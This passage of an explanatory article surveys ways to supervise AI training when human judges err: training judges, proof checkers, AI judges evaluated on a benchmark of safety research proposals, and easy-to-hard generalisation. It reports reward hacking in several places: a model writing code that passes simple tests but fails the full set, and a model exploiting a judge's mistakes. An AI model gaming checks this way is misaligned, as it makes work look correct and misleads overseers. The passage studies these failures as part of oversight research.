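The researchers first showed people each clip's total reward or regret, without telling them to use it. People's choices became more consistent with the number shown, and the learner mostly inferred better rewards from those choices. In practice, developers can't show these numbers because they don't know the true reward.

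They could, however, teach judges a method in advance. In the second experiment, ten people learned to compare total rewards, ten learned to compare regret and ten received no such training. Both kinds of training brought choices closer to the intended formula. Training in regret also improved the rewards the learner inferred, but training in total reward led to comparatively poor ones. Following a formula more closely therefore does not always make judges more useful to the learner.

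Training did not always carry over to a new task. When people practised on the delivery grid and then judged clips of a spaceship with different rewards, those trained to judge by total reward still did so, while those trained to judge by regret chose much like untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and these participants reported more difficulty concentrating. Rewording the question takes less effort than training people, but it had a significant effect only for some formulas and settings.

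All the participants had learned the true rewards before judging anything. This kind of training can correct how judges use what they know, but it can't help a chess judge see a checkmate six moves away.

### Checks that need no judge

An automatic check avoids the human judge's errors altogether. In chess, the final result of the game can serve as the check. In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, and it doesn't become less accurate when the argument is long or unfamiliar, as a human judge might.

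Proof checkers can verify arguments that people struggle to check with confidence. In 2014 a team led by the mathematician Thomas Hales completed a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Referees had spent years on Hales's original proof without being able to certify all of it. A proof checker's verdict can also serve as the reward in training. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system this way, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

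A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. Somebody still has to check that the statement means what people intended, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

Other checks are less thorough. Comparing a final answer with a known one, as in the mathematics experiment, also rewards a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Testing code rewards any program that passes the tests, and the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed the full set.

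### AI judges

Where no automatic check exists, developers can replace people with AI judges, which are cheaper and, on some questions, more accurate. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, AI judges instructed to adopt the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people assessed 78.5% of the COVID-19 claims correctly after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

AI judges do worse on questions that experts answer from experience. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the scores differ by at least two points and the researchers reported strong confidence.

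The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts' choices on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and almost every model was statistically close to guessing. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' judgements may have depended too much on how directly each proposal answered it.

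Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to chance on this task, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents at the time. The margins of error are too wide to rank the models reliably against each other.

The human figure is also uncertain. It comes from picking a different researcher at random to score each proposal. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. Discussion and the confidence filter had already raised agreement from 53% to 68% before Baig and colleagues removed pairs with similar scores, so the test covers only comparisons on which experts tend to agree. A reader commenting on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

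Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to more useful research, so the experts may sometimes agree on the wrong one.

### From cases people can judge to harder ones

Another approach, called easy-to-hard generalisation, is to collect judgements only on cases that people judge well, then rely on the trained system to apply the same standard to harder ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a capable system learns from the flawed judgements of a weaker judge and ends up outperforming it. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Burns and colleagues that showed that labels from a weak model can bring out abilities a stronger model already has.

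This can work because the judge doesn't have to teach the skill. A model that already knows a lot of mathematics only needs enough feedback to learn that people want correct solutions. But if the judge makes systematic mistakes, a capable model may learn those mistakes very well too.

Both effects appear in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the new problems, but a model trained only on its verdicts reached 72.6%. With further training, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes and became less accurate.

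Training a reward model on easy cases and then using it on hard ones has a different weakness. Suppose reviewers approve or reject short computer programs, and they find every security flaw. The reward model could learn to favour secure programs or to favour programs that look secure to a reviewer. Both rules give the same scores on short programs. They give different scores on long programs, where reviewers miss flaws, but the training data contain no long programs to show which rule is right.

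Developers can test which rule the reward model has learned by planting known flaws in some long programs and seeing how the model scores those programs. The test covers only the kinds of flaw they thought to plant. They can't run such a test directly in a field where nobody knows the right answers to hard cases.

Some evidence suggests that honesty learned in one setting can carry over to others. Liang and colleagues trained a model only on shopping conversations, then tested more generally whether it invents facts. Its average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 when the training used hindsight judgements, and fell to 0.43 when it used immediate ones. But the new tests covered different subjects and were not necessarily harder to judge.
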